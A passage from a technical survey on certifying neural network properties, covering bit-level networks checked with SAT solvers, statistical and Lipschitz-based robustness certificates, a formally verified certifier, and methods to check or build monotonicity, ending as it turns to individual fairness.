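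These networks take only zeros and ones as input. A number such as age becomes a row of bits, with more ones for higher ages. Each class has its own block of output gates, and the network predicts the class whose block outputs the most ones. Its confidence is the number of ones in that block divided by the number in all blocks.

The network has no weighted sums or softmax, so a logical formula can represent two copies of it and the one-sided property exactly. Kresse and colleagues passed this formula to Kissat, a solver that determines whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables satisfies it. The property holds if no assignment does.

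Kresse and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on the four datasets from 2024 and on a version of the income data with five classes. For fairness across ethnicity, a binary search found the lowest safe threshold within eight hours for all networks except those for German Credit with more than 100 gates per layer. All but the smallest COMPAS networks were at least as accurate as the ordinary networks from 2024. They do not compare speeds directly because they could not reproduce the 2024 running times, even after contacting the authors; some queries took minutes instead of less than 60 seconds.

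They also checked whether any input reaches each threshold. For fairness, at least one input always did. For robustness on the two-class income data, no input did when each numeric feature could change by four or five steps, so those proofs don't apply to any real decision.

The proofs are exact for the network as it runs, but they measure distance in steps between ranges of values. Kresse and colleagues divided each numerical input into at most 20 ranges, and into five for German Credit. Two people with almost the same income can be one step apart if a range boundary lies between them, while two clearly different incomes can fall in the same range, so the network receives the same value for both. The chain argument also applies here, with single steps in place of short distances, so these networks need a confidence threshold too.

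### Statistical certificates

For larger networks, researchers often estimate global robustness by testing a random sample of inputs for local robustness. Fijalkow and Gupta define global robustness for generated digits probabilistically, which suits this kind of estimate.

If N independent inputs all pass, then with 99% confidence the probability of a failure is at most the p that solves (1 − p)^N = 0.01, or roughly 4.6/N. For 10,000 inputs, this limit is below 0.05%. Statisticians call such a statement "probably approximately correct", because it has a small probability of being wrong and allows a small share of exceptions even when it is right. The limit does not depend on the size of the network, although the computation needed to test each input does.

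This approach avoids the chain argument without a confidence threshold, because it allows some inputs to lie near a boundary and measures how common they are. In the example with scores x and 0, if x is uniformly distributed between −10 and 10 and δ = 1.5, then 15% of inputs are close enough to the boundary for their class to change.

A proof covers every input in the domain, whereas a statistical certificate applies only to the distribution from which the sample came. If a system processes a million inputs a day, a failure rate of 0.05% allows 500 failures a day. An attacker can also search for these rare failures. If each input is tested with an attack instead of a local proof, an input may pass only because the attack was too weak.

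Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compared VHAGaR with sampling in a test of whether a black square of 3 by 3 pixels can make a classifier label a 2 as a 3. VHAGaR computed the exact smallest safe margin, while the sampling estimates were only about a third as large. Someone who relied on the sampling estimates would have trusted decisions that the square can still change.

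## Certified bounds on Lipschitz constants

The verifiers for global robustness described so far search over pairs of inputs. A Lipschitz constant makes this search unnecessary because it limits how fast the scores can change anywhere in the domain. Computing a good upper bound on the constant can take hours, but certifying a new input then takes only one run of the network and a few comparisons.

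### From a constant to a safe radius

The Lipschitz constant of f over a region X is the smallest L for which ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ in X. It is global if X is the whole input space, and local if X is a smaller region, such as a ball around one input. A local constant is never larger than the global one.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines the Lipschitz constant for any choice of distance on the inputs and outputs, and its value depends on that choice. For f(x) = x₁ + x₂, the constant is 2 if distance is the largest change in any single input, and √2 if it is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The results in this section use Euclidean distance unless stated otherwise. On a 28 by 28 image, a Euclidean distance of 0.3 allows one pixel to change by 0.3 of its range, or all 784 pixels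 to change by about 0.011 each.

Suppose a classifier's two highest scores at x differ by a margin m, and the input then moves by a distance r. The list of scores moves by at most L · r. The margin shrinks fastest if the top score falls and the other rises by the same amount t. The list then moves by √2 · t and the margin shrinks by 2t, so a movement of L · r can shrink the margin by at most √2 · L · r. The same limit applies to the gap between the top score and any other score. The class therefore cannot change as long as

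r < m / (√2 · L).

With scores of 5, 3 and 1 and L = 4, the safe radius is 2/(√2 · 4), or about 0.35. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) also gives the formula for other distances. If distance means the largest single change, the factor √2 becomes 2, because each score can then move by the full L · r.

L does not depend on x, so the same bound certifies every input. An input near a decision boundary has a small margin and gets a small radius, so these certificates don't conflict with the chain argument. As Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate establishes only that the prediction is stable, and a confidently wrong prediction can also be stable.

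A more precise version bounds the Lipschitz constant of the difference between each pair of scores. Suppose the network predicts class j at x, and Lᵢⱼ is a Lipschitz bound for fⱼ − fᵢ. If fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x) > r · Lᵢⱼ for every other class i, no perturbation of size up to r changes the prediction.

### Multiplying the norms of the layers

The easiest bound to compute treats each layer separately. A layer's weight matrix stretches distances by at most its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Since biases don't change distances and ReLUs never increase them, the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

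This bound can be too high even with two ReLUs. The network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

computes y = x, so its constant is 1. The first layer turns x into (x, −x), which is √2 times as long. The second layer subtracts one number from another, which can also stretch a distance by √2. The product is 2. This would be correct if both ReLUs could be active at once, since y would then be x − (−x) = 2x, but for every x other than 0 exactly one of them is active.

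Such errors multiply in deep networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) tested a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons whose product bound was about 3 · 10¹⁰. At the centre of the region studied, the gradient norm was only 0.0015. The constant over a larger region may be much higher, but the gap shows that the product bound can be uninformative about the network's behaviour near a given input.

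Tighter constants for the activations also lower the bound. Luo and colleagues show that the sigmoid has a Lipschitz constant of ¼, although earlier work had listed it as 1. For a network with five sigmoid layers, this correction lowers the product bound by a factor of 1,024.

### Limiting the slopes of the ReLUs

The gradient of a ReLU network is fixed on each linear piece, so the network's Lipschitz constant over a box is the largest gradient norm among the pieces inside it. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so most methods are designed to compute a tight upper bound.

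Their own method, SeqLip, replaces each ReLU's slope with a free number between 0 and 1. It splits the network at its activations and looks for the slopes that stretch distances most in each part. This captures some cancellation between neurons. The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, and its product bound is again 2. With slopes s₁ and s₂, its gradient is s₁ − s₂, which is at most 1 in absolute value, so SeqLip finds the true constant. For y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, the gradient is s₁ + s₂, so SeqLip still returns 2 although the true constant is 1.

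The largest stretch always occurs when every slope is exactly 0 or 1, so a layer of 40 ReLUs has 2⁴⁰ possible combinations of slopes. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests on networks with 40 neurons per layer, SeqLip failed to finish within ten minutes even with five layers.

**LipSDP**, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids listing the combinations. It uses the fact that a ReLU's output gap e lies between 0 and its input gap d, which one inequality expresses:

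e · (e − d) ≤ 0.

This describes exactly the two triangles from the section on difference variables, without the extra area that a linear relaxation adds. LipSDP looks for a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron and a number F > 0 such that

‖Δx‖² − F · ‖Δy‖² + Σᵢ λᵢ eᵢ(eᵢ − dᵢ) ≥ 0

for all possible values of the gaps, where Δx and Δy are the changes in the network's input and output. The sum is never positive, so ‖Δx‖² must be at least F · ‖Δy‖². The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1/√F, and LipSDP makes F as large as possible.

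For the absolute value, setting λ₁ = λ₂ = 2 and F = 1 turns the left side into (Δx − e₁ + e₂)², which is never negative, so this proves a bound of 1. For the network with the minus sign, the best F is ¼ and the bound remains 2, because the inequalities limit each ReLU separately and still allow both to have slope 1.

Finding the weights means solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that requires a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. The matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, and the solver must handle all layers together, so the running time rises steeply with depth. Using a single weight for each layer saves time but loosens the bound. Users can also split the network into parts and multiply their bounds, but this ignores the connections between the parts.

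### Working through the network layer by layer

LipSDP's matrix connects each layer only to its neighbours. In 2024 Xu and Sivaranjani used this structure in ECLipsE, which chooses the weights one layer at a time and passes a small matrix summarising all earlier layers on to the next. Computation therefore grows linearly with the number of layers. The bound can be somewhat looser than LipSDP's because ECLipsE fixes the weights of early layers before it reaches later ones. A faster version replaces the small optimisation problem at each layer with a formula.

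ECLipsE-Gen-Local, from 2025, computes bounds over a ball around a chosen input. At each layer it

1. computes a Lipschitz bound for each neuron's input;
2. runs the network at the centre of the ball and uses this bound to find the range of each neuron's input;
3. fixes the slope at 1 if the whole range is positive and at 0 if it is negative, and otherwise allows any slope from 0 to 1;
4. chooses the weights for the layer and passes the matrix on.

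In the example y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), suppose x lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The first ReLU then has slope 1 and the second has slope 0, so the method finds the true constant. If the region includes 0 in its interior, both slopes remain free and the bound is 2 again.

On a random network with 40 layers of 100 neurons, the most precise version gave a bound more than ten million times lower than LipSDP's. The comparison favours the newer method, because its bound holds only within a distance of 1 from one point, while LipSDP's holds for all inputs. Xu and Sivaranjani also had to split the network into ten-layer parts for LipSDP to finish within an hour. The random networks had only five inputs, so the factor may be very different for image classifiers.

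They also tested a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained to have small gradients. Its product bound was 236. On a sample of 20 images, local bounds gave certified radii 6.14 times larger on average. Local bounds must be calculated separately for each input, however, which loses the main advantage of a global bound. The version that uses only formulas adds very little time, but its bounds are looser.

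For small ReLU networks, MILP solvers can compute the exact constant. Jordan and Dimakis published such a method in 2020 for distances that linear constraints can express, such as the largest change in any one coordinate. Each ReLU's binary variable also gives its slope, and further constraints ensure that some input produces this combination of slopes. In the example, positive x gives slopes 1 and 0, and negative x gives 0 and 1, so the gradient is 1 in both cases. The program has to exclude x = 0, where both ReLUs receive 0, because the encoding would otherwise let both have slope 1 and return 2.

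The table shows what each method gives for the two small networks, whose true constant is 1.

| Method | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 2 | 2 | One norm per layer |
| SeqLip | 1 | 2 | Up to 2ⁿ combinations in a layer of n ReLUs |
| LipSDP | 1 | 2 | One large matrix for all layers |
| ECLipsE | 1 | 2 | A small matrix problem per layer |
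| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, x from 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 1 | The same, repeated for each region |
| Exact MILP | 1 | 1 | Up to 2ⁿ combinations for all n ReLUs in the network |

### Training a network against its own bound

A loose bound is less of a problem if the network learns to keep it low. This is the idea behind Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's globally robust networks, the classifiers with the extra class "not robust here". If the ordinary scores favour class j and r is the required radius, the extra class has the score

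max over i ≠ j of ( fᵢ(x) + r · Lᵢⱼ ).

If fⱼ(x) is higher than the extra score, its gap over every other class i exceeds r · Lᵢⱼ and the prediction is certified. For example, suppose the two highest scores are 5 and 3, the Lipschitz bound on their difference is 4, and no other class is competitive. At r = 0.3 the extra score is 3 + 0.3 · 4 = 4.2, so the network returns its normal prediction. At r = 0.6 the extra score is 3 + 0.6 · 4 = 5.4, so the network returns the extra class.

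During training, returning the extra class counts as an error. The bounds Lᵢⱼ depend on the weights, so gradient descent can correct the error by widening the gap or lowering the bound. Training uses the product of layer norms, which takes little enough computation to estimate repeatedly.

The resulting bounds can be nearly tight. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) trained a digit classifier with eight hidden layers in this way. A certifier based on the product of norms certified 95.74% of 10,000 test images at a distance of 0.3. Attacks failed on 97.46%, so a perfect certifier could have certified at most 1.72 percentage points more.

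Other designs keep the norm of every layer at or below 1, so that the product bound is at most 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The first is to add a penalty during training that pushes the weight matrices towards orthogonal ones, which preserve all lengths, but this does not guarantee orthogonality. The second is to compute the weights from unrestricted parameters. For example, the matrix (I − A + Aᵀ)(I + A − Aᵀ)⁻¹ is orthogonal for any square matrix A, where I is the identity matrix. The third is to use an optimiser that keeps the matrices orthogonal at every step. Designers can also control slopes in this way to make a network monotone.

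ReLUs fit these designs poorly because they discard part of the signal. Some designs instead sort pairs of values, which preserves the length of the vector. To compute the absolute value, a network can turn x into (x/√2, −x/√2), put the larger value first, subtract the second from the first and divide by √2. Both weight layers have norm 1, so the product bound is 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant.

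### When a computed bound is too low

A safe radius is the margin divided by L, so underestimating L makes the radius too large. Leino and colleagues' code estimated spectral norms by power iteration. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector v by MᵀM, where M is the weight matrix, and then uses ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ as the estimate. The spectral norm is the largest value this ratio can take, so in exact arithmetic the estimate is never too high and is usually slightly too low. The estimate can be adequate for training, but it does not give a sound certificate.

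Tobler and colleagues also found three flaws in the code itself:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to each vector's length before dividing by it. In layers with small weights, this made the estimated norm far too low.
- If all of a network's scores were equal, the code certified the prediction at any distance, although such an input lies on a decision boundary.
- With weights of around 10⁻³⁸, floating-point rounding produced a Lipschitz constant of 0, so the code certified everything.

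They exploited the first of these by taking an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halving the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. This barely affects the true Lipschitz constants. The code then certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58. Attacks within that distance succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images. Someone could publish such a network with a false claim of robustness, and users who checked the claim with this code would confirm it.

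Gram iteration never underestimates the spectral norm. It repeatedly replaces M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm each time. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never below the spectral norm, and takes one more square root for each replacement to undo the squaring. For a layer that doubles one input and leaves another unchanged, the true norm is 2. Power iteration from the vector (1, 1) gives 1.58 at the start, 1.96 after one step and 1.997 after two, while Gram iteration gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001.

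Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier that uses Gram iteration in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about programs. They proved that if the certifier accepts a list of scores for a distance r, then any input that produces those scores has the same class as every input within r of it. The certifier calculates with exact fractions. When it shortens a number to 16 decimal places, it adds a limit on the resulting error to the bound, and it never underestimates square roots. The proof assumes a few standard theorems about vectors and matrices.

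The table shows its results on three networks trained with Leino and colleagues' method. The last column gives the share of test images that the network classified correctly and the certifier accepted.

| Images | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Distance | Time to compute bounds | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,024 | 98.4% | 0.3 | 17 min | 95.40% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 1,664 | 89.1% | 0.25 | 20 min | 79.54% |
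| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 57.7% | 0.141 | 19 h | 35.95% |

After this calculation, certifying each prediction took about 8 milliseconds, regardless of network size. The older code's figures were only 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points higher on the same networks. Its flaws therefore made little difference for normally trained networks, and the main danger is that someone could choose weights or inputs to exploit them.

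The new certifier works only on fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Its proof also does not cover rounding in the network itself, so the certifier can still accept a prediction that rounding would change.

### Certified accuracy on larger networks

The low CIFAR-10 result in the table mainly reflects the type of network. Tobler and colleagues cite a 2024 result from Hu and colleagues, who reported a certified accuracy of 78.1% at the same distance, using a more advanced design and no verified certifier. The distance is small. If all 3,072 colour values in a photograph change equally, each can change by about 0.65/255 of its range.

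Brau and colleagues do not rank the current designs, because the best choice depends on the available memory, the available computing power and the required radius. They report that training on artificially generated images has raised certified accuracy by up to 8%. In one study on CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training data added about 5%, so further gains quickly require much more data.

Network size alone is no longer the main obstacle. LipNeXt, published in 2026, extends the approach to networks with billions of parameters and uses orthogonal matrices to keep the Lipschitz constant at 1. It trains with low-precision arithmetic to save computation, but Brau and colleagues warn that its bound then depends on rounding throughout training and certification.

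Transformers, the networks behind large language models, pose a different problem, because their standard attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant. Attention replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items. The weights depend on products of the items, so their sensitivity grows with the size of the input. Take a sequence of two numbers, a and b, and set all learned weights to 1. The output for a is

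(e^(a·a) · a + e^(a·b) · b) / (e^(a·a) + e^(a·b)).

At a = 0, this output changes at a rate of ½ + b²/4 as a increases. The rate is 25.5 for b = 10 and about 2,500 for b = 100, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for every b.

Attention has a Lipschitz constant if its inputs stay within a fixed range. Luo and colleagues list several upper bounds for this case, which grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. Researchers have also replaced the dot products in attention with squared distances, which gives a finite global constant for a fixed sequence length, but this constant also grows with the length. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

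## Monotonicity: checking it and building it in

Monotonicity concerns only the direction of a network's slope, whereas a Lipschitz constant limits its steepness. A bank may require that an applicant's predicted default risk never falls when the ratio of debt to income rises and all other inputs stay the same. A hospital may require that a higher dose never lowers the predicted toxicity. The requirement usually covers only some of the inputs. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) uses loan-default data with 28 inputs, five of them monotone. Risk should not fall as past bankruptcies or the ratio of debt to income increase, and it should not rise as credit score, income or length of employment increase. Reversing the sign of an input turns a decreasing requirement into an increasing one, so it is enough to consider outputs that must not fall.

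### The sign of the slope in each piece

The slope of a ReLU network in input i is constant inside each linear piece. If this slope is at least 0 in every piece that overlaps the domain, the network is monotone in input i. This is because raising input i moves along a straight line through finitely many pieces, and the output changes by the sum of slope times distance over those pieces. Any piece that overlaps the domain and has a negative slope contains a counterexample. This check needs one copy of the network, whereas self-composition needs two.

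The function f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1) shows why only reachable pieces count. Its two ReLUs have four combinations of states:

| ReLU(2x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Slope of f | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | x < 0 |
| Active | Inactive | 2 | 0 < x < 1 |
| Active | Active | 1 | x > 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 | Nowhere |

The function never decreases, even though one of its weights is negative, because the combination with slope −1 would require x to be both below 0 and above 1.

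With several monotone inputs, a verifier can check the slope for each input separately, provided it covers the whole domain. Checking each input separately around a single data point, for example with plots, is not enough. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, Liu and colleagues found a person whose predicted risk never fell when any one of the four monotone inputs rose, yet lowering several of them together raised the predicted risk.

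### A lower bound on the slope

Liu and colleagues turned the slope check into a mixed-integer linear program. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ), the slope in input k is

Σᵢ zᵢ aᵢ wᵢₖ,

where zᵢ is 1 if ReLU i is active and 0 if it is inactive. Two constraints connect each zᵢ to the input:

wᵢ · x + bᵢ ≤ uᵢzᵢ and wᵢ · x + bᵢ ≥ lᵢ(1 − zᵢ),

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the lowest and highest values that the ReLU's input can take. The solver minimises the slope over all x in the domain, and a minimum of at least 0 proves monotonicity. It can also stop early, as soon as it has a lower bound of at least 0.

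For the example on the range from −2 to 2, a relaxation that allows fractional zᵢ gives a lower bound of −2/3, which is too low to prove monotonicity. With binary zᵢ, the minimum is 0, so the proof succeeds. However, when a ReLU's input is exactly 0, the constraints allow either value of zᵢ, and the program can combine ReLU slopes into a total slope that no linear piece of the network has. For 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which equals ReLU(x), it returns −1 at x = 0. A negative minimum therefore does not always mean that the network violates monotonicity.

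In a deeper network, the slope is a sum over all paths from the input to the output, and a path contributes only if every ReLU on it is active. A direct encoding gives each path its own binary variable. Three hidden layers of 20 neurons have 8,000 paths, and Liu and colleagues expect that solvers could not handle such a network within an hour. They therefore divide the network into blocks of two layers and require every block to be monotone. This guarantees that the whole network is monotone, but it is stricter than necessary because a monotone network can contain blocks that are not monotone. To let the remaining inputs raise or lower the output, they disconnect half of each block's output neurons from the monotone inputs and leave those neurons unrestricted.

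An ordinary trained network would usually fail this check, so training and checking alternate:

1. Train the network with its usual loss plus λ times a penalty on negative slopes, starting with λ = 1.
2. Compute a lower bound on the slopes of each block.
3. If a bound is negative, multiply λ by 10 and train again. Otherwise stop.

The penalty averages the squared negative slopes over 1,024 random points, redrawn at every training step. Because the lowest slope tended to end up just below 0, Liu and colleagues added a small margin b. Their printed formula, max(b, −slope)², does not push up slopes between −b and 0. A penalty such as max(0, b − slope)² would have the intended effect.

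Liu and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with between 5,606 and about 489,000 cases. On COMPAS, the network had 23,112 parameters and an accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 67.9% for the best earlier monotone network, which had 31,403 parameters. On the loan data, the accuracies were 65.2% and 65.1%, respectively. Checking a block with 100 hidden neurons took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer, but they consider exact solutions impractical at around 1,000 binary variables. Random points also give poor coverage of a domain with hundreds of inputs. For a dataset with 276 inputs, they added a layer that compresses the non-monotone inputs to ten numbers.

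A check that needs much less computation multiplies the weights along each path and accepts the network if no product is negative. In four of the certified networks, between 28% and 43% of the paths had negative products, so this check would have rejected all four.

### Visiting the pieces one by one

The traversal method of Xu and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo avoids both the binary variables and the division into blocks. In each linear piece it visits, the states of all ReLUs are known, so multiplying the weight matrices of the active neurons gives the slope, even in a deep network. If the slopes in all visited pieces have the same sign, the network is monotone over the region. Otherwise, the method returns the pieces where the slope has the wrong sign. A bank could use these to see which applicants a violation affects.

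The monotonicity experiment covered only one region of the 91-piece network described earlier. That region contained five pieces, one of which violated the requirement. Larger regions contain more pieces, so the method suits small regions better than whole domains.

### Correcting predictions as they are made

*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman et al., 2020) presents COMET, a tool that guarantees monotone predictions even when the network itself is not monotone. For each new input x, COMET uses a solver to find the network's highest output over all inputs x′ that are no larger than x in the monotone features and equal to it in the others. It returns this output instead of f(x). The resulting function, called the upper envelope, can't decrease when a monotone feature increases, because the increase only adds candidates to the set the solver searches.

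The earlier example y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls. Its upper envelope stays at 0.5 from there on, so the prediction at x = 0.9 changes from 0.1 to 0.5. COMET can also use a lower envelope, which takes the lowest output over all larger inputs. On the range from −1 to 1, this would be 0 everywhere, because y is 0 at x = 1. COMET picks the envelope that gives better results on the training data.

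With several monotone features, the solver must search over all of them jointly, because combining separate searches can produce a function that still decreases in places. This search is still much easier than verifying the whole network, since x is fixed and only the monotone features vary. On Auto MPG, a dataset of car fuel economy, correcting a prediction added a few seconds, while finding the worst pair of inputs for just one feature took 48 minutes. The time per prediction grows with the size of the network.

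COMET can also retrain the network on its monotonicity violations. For each training example, the solver finds the worst violation above and below it. In regression, COMET then labels all three points with the average of their predictions. In classification, it gives the violating points the training example's label. Retraining removed 62% of the violations on test data on average, so a guarantee still requires the envelope.

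On Auto MPG, up to half of the data points had a monotonicity violation before any correction. The ordinary network had a mean squared error of 9.33. With three monotone features, the envelope alone raised the error to 9.63, and retraining followed by the envelope lowered it to 8.81. The results varied by about 2 to 3 between runs, so these differences are weak evidence that monotonicity improves accuracy, but they suggest that enforcing it does little harm to accuracy.

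### Monotone by construction

A designer can also choose a structure that is monotone for every setting of its parameters. The simplest allows only non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions. Raising an input then cannot lower any weighted sum in the first layer, or therefore in any later layer. To keep the weights non-negative, the network can use |w| or w² as the weight while training adjusts an unrestricted number w. If the output must be monotone in only some inputs, the sign restriction in the first layer applies only to those inputs' weights. In *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025), the first layer uses |w| for an input that should raise the output, −|w| for one that should lower it and w itself for the rest, and all later weights are non-negative.

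Non-negative weights are sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary, as ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1) shows. Other designs obtain the guarantee differently.

**Min-max networks**, which Joseph Sill introduced in 1998, compute several groups of linear functions with non-negative weights. They take the highest value in each group and output the lowest of these values, so raising an input never lowers the output. The example above equals min(max(0, 2x), max(0, x + 1)). Min-max networks can approximate any continuous monotone function, but only one linear function determines the output for a given input, so each training example adjusts only that function. In a smooth version that Christian Igel published in 2024, each example adjusts all of them.

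**Lattice networks** store output values at the corners of a grid and interpolate between them. With two inputs between 0 and 1, let v₀₀, v₁₀, v₀₁ and v₁₁ be the values at the four corners. The slope in the first input is

(1 − x₂)(v₁₀ − v₀₀) + x₂(v₁₁ − v₀₁),

which is never negative if v₁₀ ≥ v₀₀ and v₁₁ ≥ v₀₁. Monotonicity thus becomes a list of simple inequalities between parameters. A grid with two values for each of 13 inputs already has 8,192 corners, so practical designs combine many small lattices.

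Wehenkel and Louppe (2019) train a network g whose output is always positive and predict f(x) = c + ∫₀ˣ g(t) dt. The slope of f is g(x), so f always increases with x, even though the weights of g can have any sign. The other inputs can influence both g and c. Each prediction requires numerical integration, which means running g many times.

**Lipschitz-bounded networks** offset any fall with a steady rise. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams published this design in 2023. If changing any one monotone input by an amount t changes g by at most λt, then

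f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the monotone inputs)

never falls. In the example, f(x) = x + g(x), where g has slopes −1, 1 and 0, so λ = 1 is enough. The slope of f in a monotone input cannot exceed 2λ, which also limits how strongly small input changes affect the prediction. The guarantee depends on a sound Lipschitz bound for g.

### The convexity limit

If every activation is a ReLU, a network with non-negative weights can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. This is because ReLU is convex and non-decreasing, and combining such functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function. The function ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1) has a slope that drops from 2 to 1 at x = 1, so no such network can represent it. Its values at 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 2 and 3, and a network of this kind, whatever its size, is off by at least 0.25 at one of these points. In the credit example,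 the predicted risk could never level off, so a tenth missed payment would have to add at least as much risk as the first.

Older designs used bounded activations such as the sigmoid, whose output stays between a lower and an upper limit. Mikulincer and Reichman proved in 2022 that four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function if each hidden neuron outputs only 0 or 1. But bounded activations often have slopes close to 0, which slows training, and the network's output can't follow a trend beyond a fixed range.

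In 2023 Runje and Shankaranarayana combined three activations in each layer. These were a convex one such as the ReLU, its reflection −ReLU(−z), which equals min(z, 0), and a bounded one. Their proof that the design can approximate any monotone function relied on the bounded activation. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, showed that it is unnecessary. Four layers are enough if the activations alternate between the ReLU and its reflection. For instance, ReLU(min(cx, 0) + 1) is 1 for all x ≥ 0 and 0 for x ≤ −1/c, so a large c makes it almost a step. The function from the table also has such a form for x up to 10:

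f(x) = ReLU(min(x − 10, 0) + min(x − 1, 0) + 11).

All weights here are positive. Since min(x − 1, 0) = −ReLU(1 − x), the reflected ReLU is the same as an ordinary ReLU with a negative weight before it and another after it. A four-layer network with ordinary ReLUs and only non-positive weights can therefore approximate any monotone function, although one with non-negative weights cannot.

Sartor and colleagues use this equivalence to remove the restriction on the parameters. Each layer splits its weight matrix W into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻ and computes

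W⁺ · ReLU(x) + W⁻ · ReLU(−x) + b.

Neither W⁺ReLU(x) nor W⁻ReLU(−x) can decrease as x increases. In the second product, ReLU(−x) never increases with x, and multiplying by the nonpositive weights W⁻ reverses its direction. The sign of each weight is learned during training and determines whether that weight multiplies ReLU(x) or ReLU(−x).

### Accuracy in recent comparisons

*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) proposes another design, MKAN, which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Each curve consists of polynomial pieces and rises if its coefficients are in increasing order. MKAN keeps the coefficients in this order by computing each one as the previous one plus an exponential, which is always positive.

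The table combines their results with those of Sartor and colleagues. The two middle columns give accuracy on COMPAS and the loan data, and the last gives the mean squared error on Auto MPG. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, is used here with monotone constraints.

| Method | COMPAS | Loan defaults | Auto MPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 68.5% | 63.7% | – |
| Penalty and proof (Liu and colleagues) | 68.8% | 65.2% | – |
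| COMET | – | – | 8.81 |
| Non-negative weights with sigmoids | 69.3% | 65.2% | 10.31 |
| Min-max | 67.8% | 64.9% | 10.14 |
| Smooth min-max | 69.5% | 65.4% | 7.51 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 13.34 |
| Three activations | 69.2% | 65.3% | 8.37 |
| Lipschitz-bounded | 69.3% | 65.4% | 7.58 |
| Sign-dependent activation (Sartor and colleagues) | 69.5% | 65.4% | 7.34 |
| MKAN | 69.6% | 65.5% | 6.7 |

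On Auto MPG, the newer designs have clearly lower errors than the classical min-max and lattice networks, but MKAN's result varied by 4.2, so its lead is weak evidence that it is better. On COMPAS, all results are within 1.8 percentage points of each other, or about 22 people in Liu and colleagues' test set of 1,235. Many figures for older methods match those in earlier papers, so the table's rows do not come from one controlled experiment. Liu and colleagues reported 67.3% on COMPAS for non-negative weights, two points below the figure in the table, so differences in implementation can matter as much as the choice of design. Krasnov and colleagues did not include Sartor and colleagues' network in their comparison.

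### Proof after training or monotone design

In 2020 the case for checking after training was better accuracy, because the available monotone designs were either too restrictive or hard to train. The newer designs have largely removed this advantage. They can approximate any monotone function, match or exceed the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' networks on COMPAS and the loan data, and need no solver.

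A proof from Liu and colleagues' method holds for one set of weights over one bounded domain, so every retraining requires a new proof. Non-negative weights guarantee monotonicity for all inputs and after any further training. Rounding does not break this guarantee if the computer always adds the terms in the same order, because rounding never makes the larger of two numbers the smaller. COMET's guarantee covers only the corrected predictions, so the solver has to remain part of the finished system.

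Checking is still the only option for someone, such as an auditor, who must assess an existing network without changing it. Current verifiers can check monotonicity at least locally, as in the competition's checks on component life.

No method can establish that the output should be monotone in the chosen inputs. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that users could impose monotonicity where it is wrong, and that a monotone model can keep the original model's biases.

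Many lenders use neither approach for credit scoring. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes decision-tree methods that enforce monotonicity while building each tree as the de facto standard in the field. It also cites a benchmark in which deep networks were no better than such tree methods on standard credit data. However, XGBoost has the lowest accuracy in the loan column above.

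## Certificates of individual fairness

Monotonicity allows an input to move a decision in only one direction, while individual fairness requires that inputs such as gender or ethnicity not affect the decision at all. More generally, individual fairness requires that people who are alike in all relevant respects get the same or a similar decision. Someone must define who counts as alike before a verifier can prove this.

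### Three definitions

Let x and x′ describe two people whom a network f assesses.

**Attribute-only fairness**, the form in the earlier table of relational properties, requires that x and x′ get the same class whenever they differ only in protected attributes. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) uses this as its basic definition.

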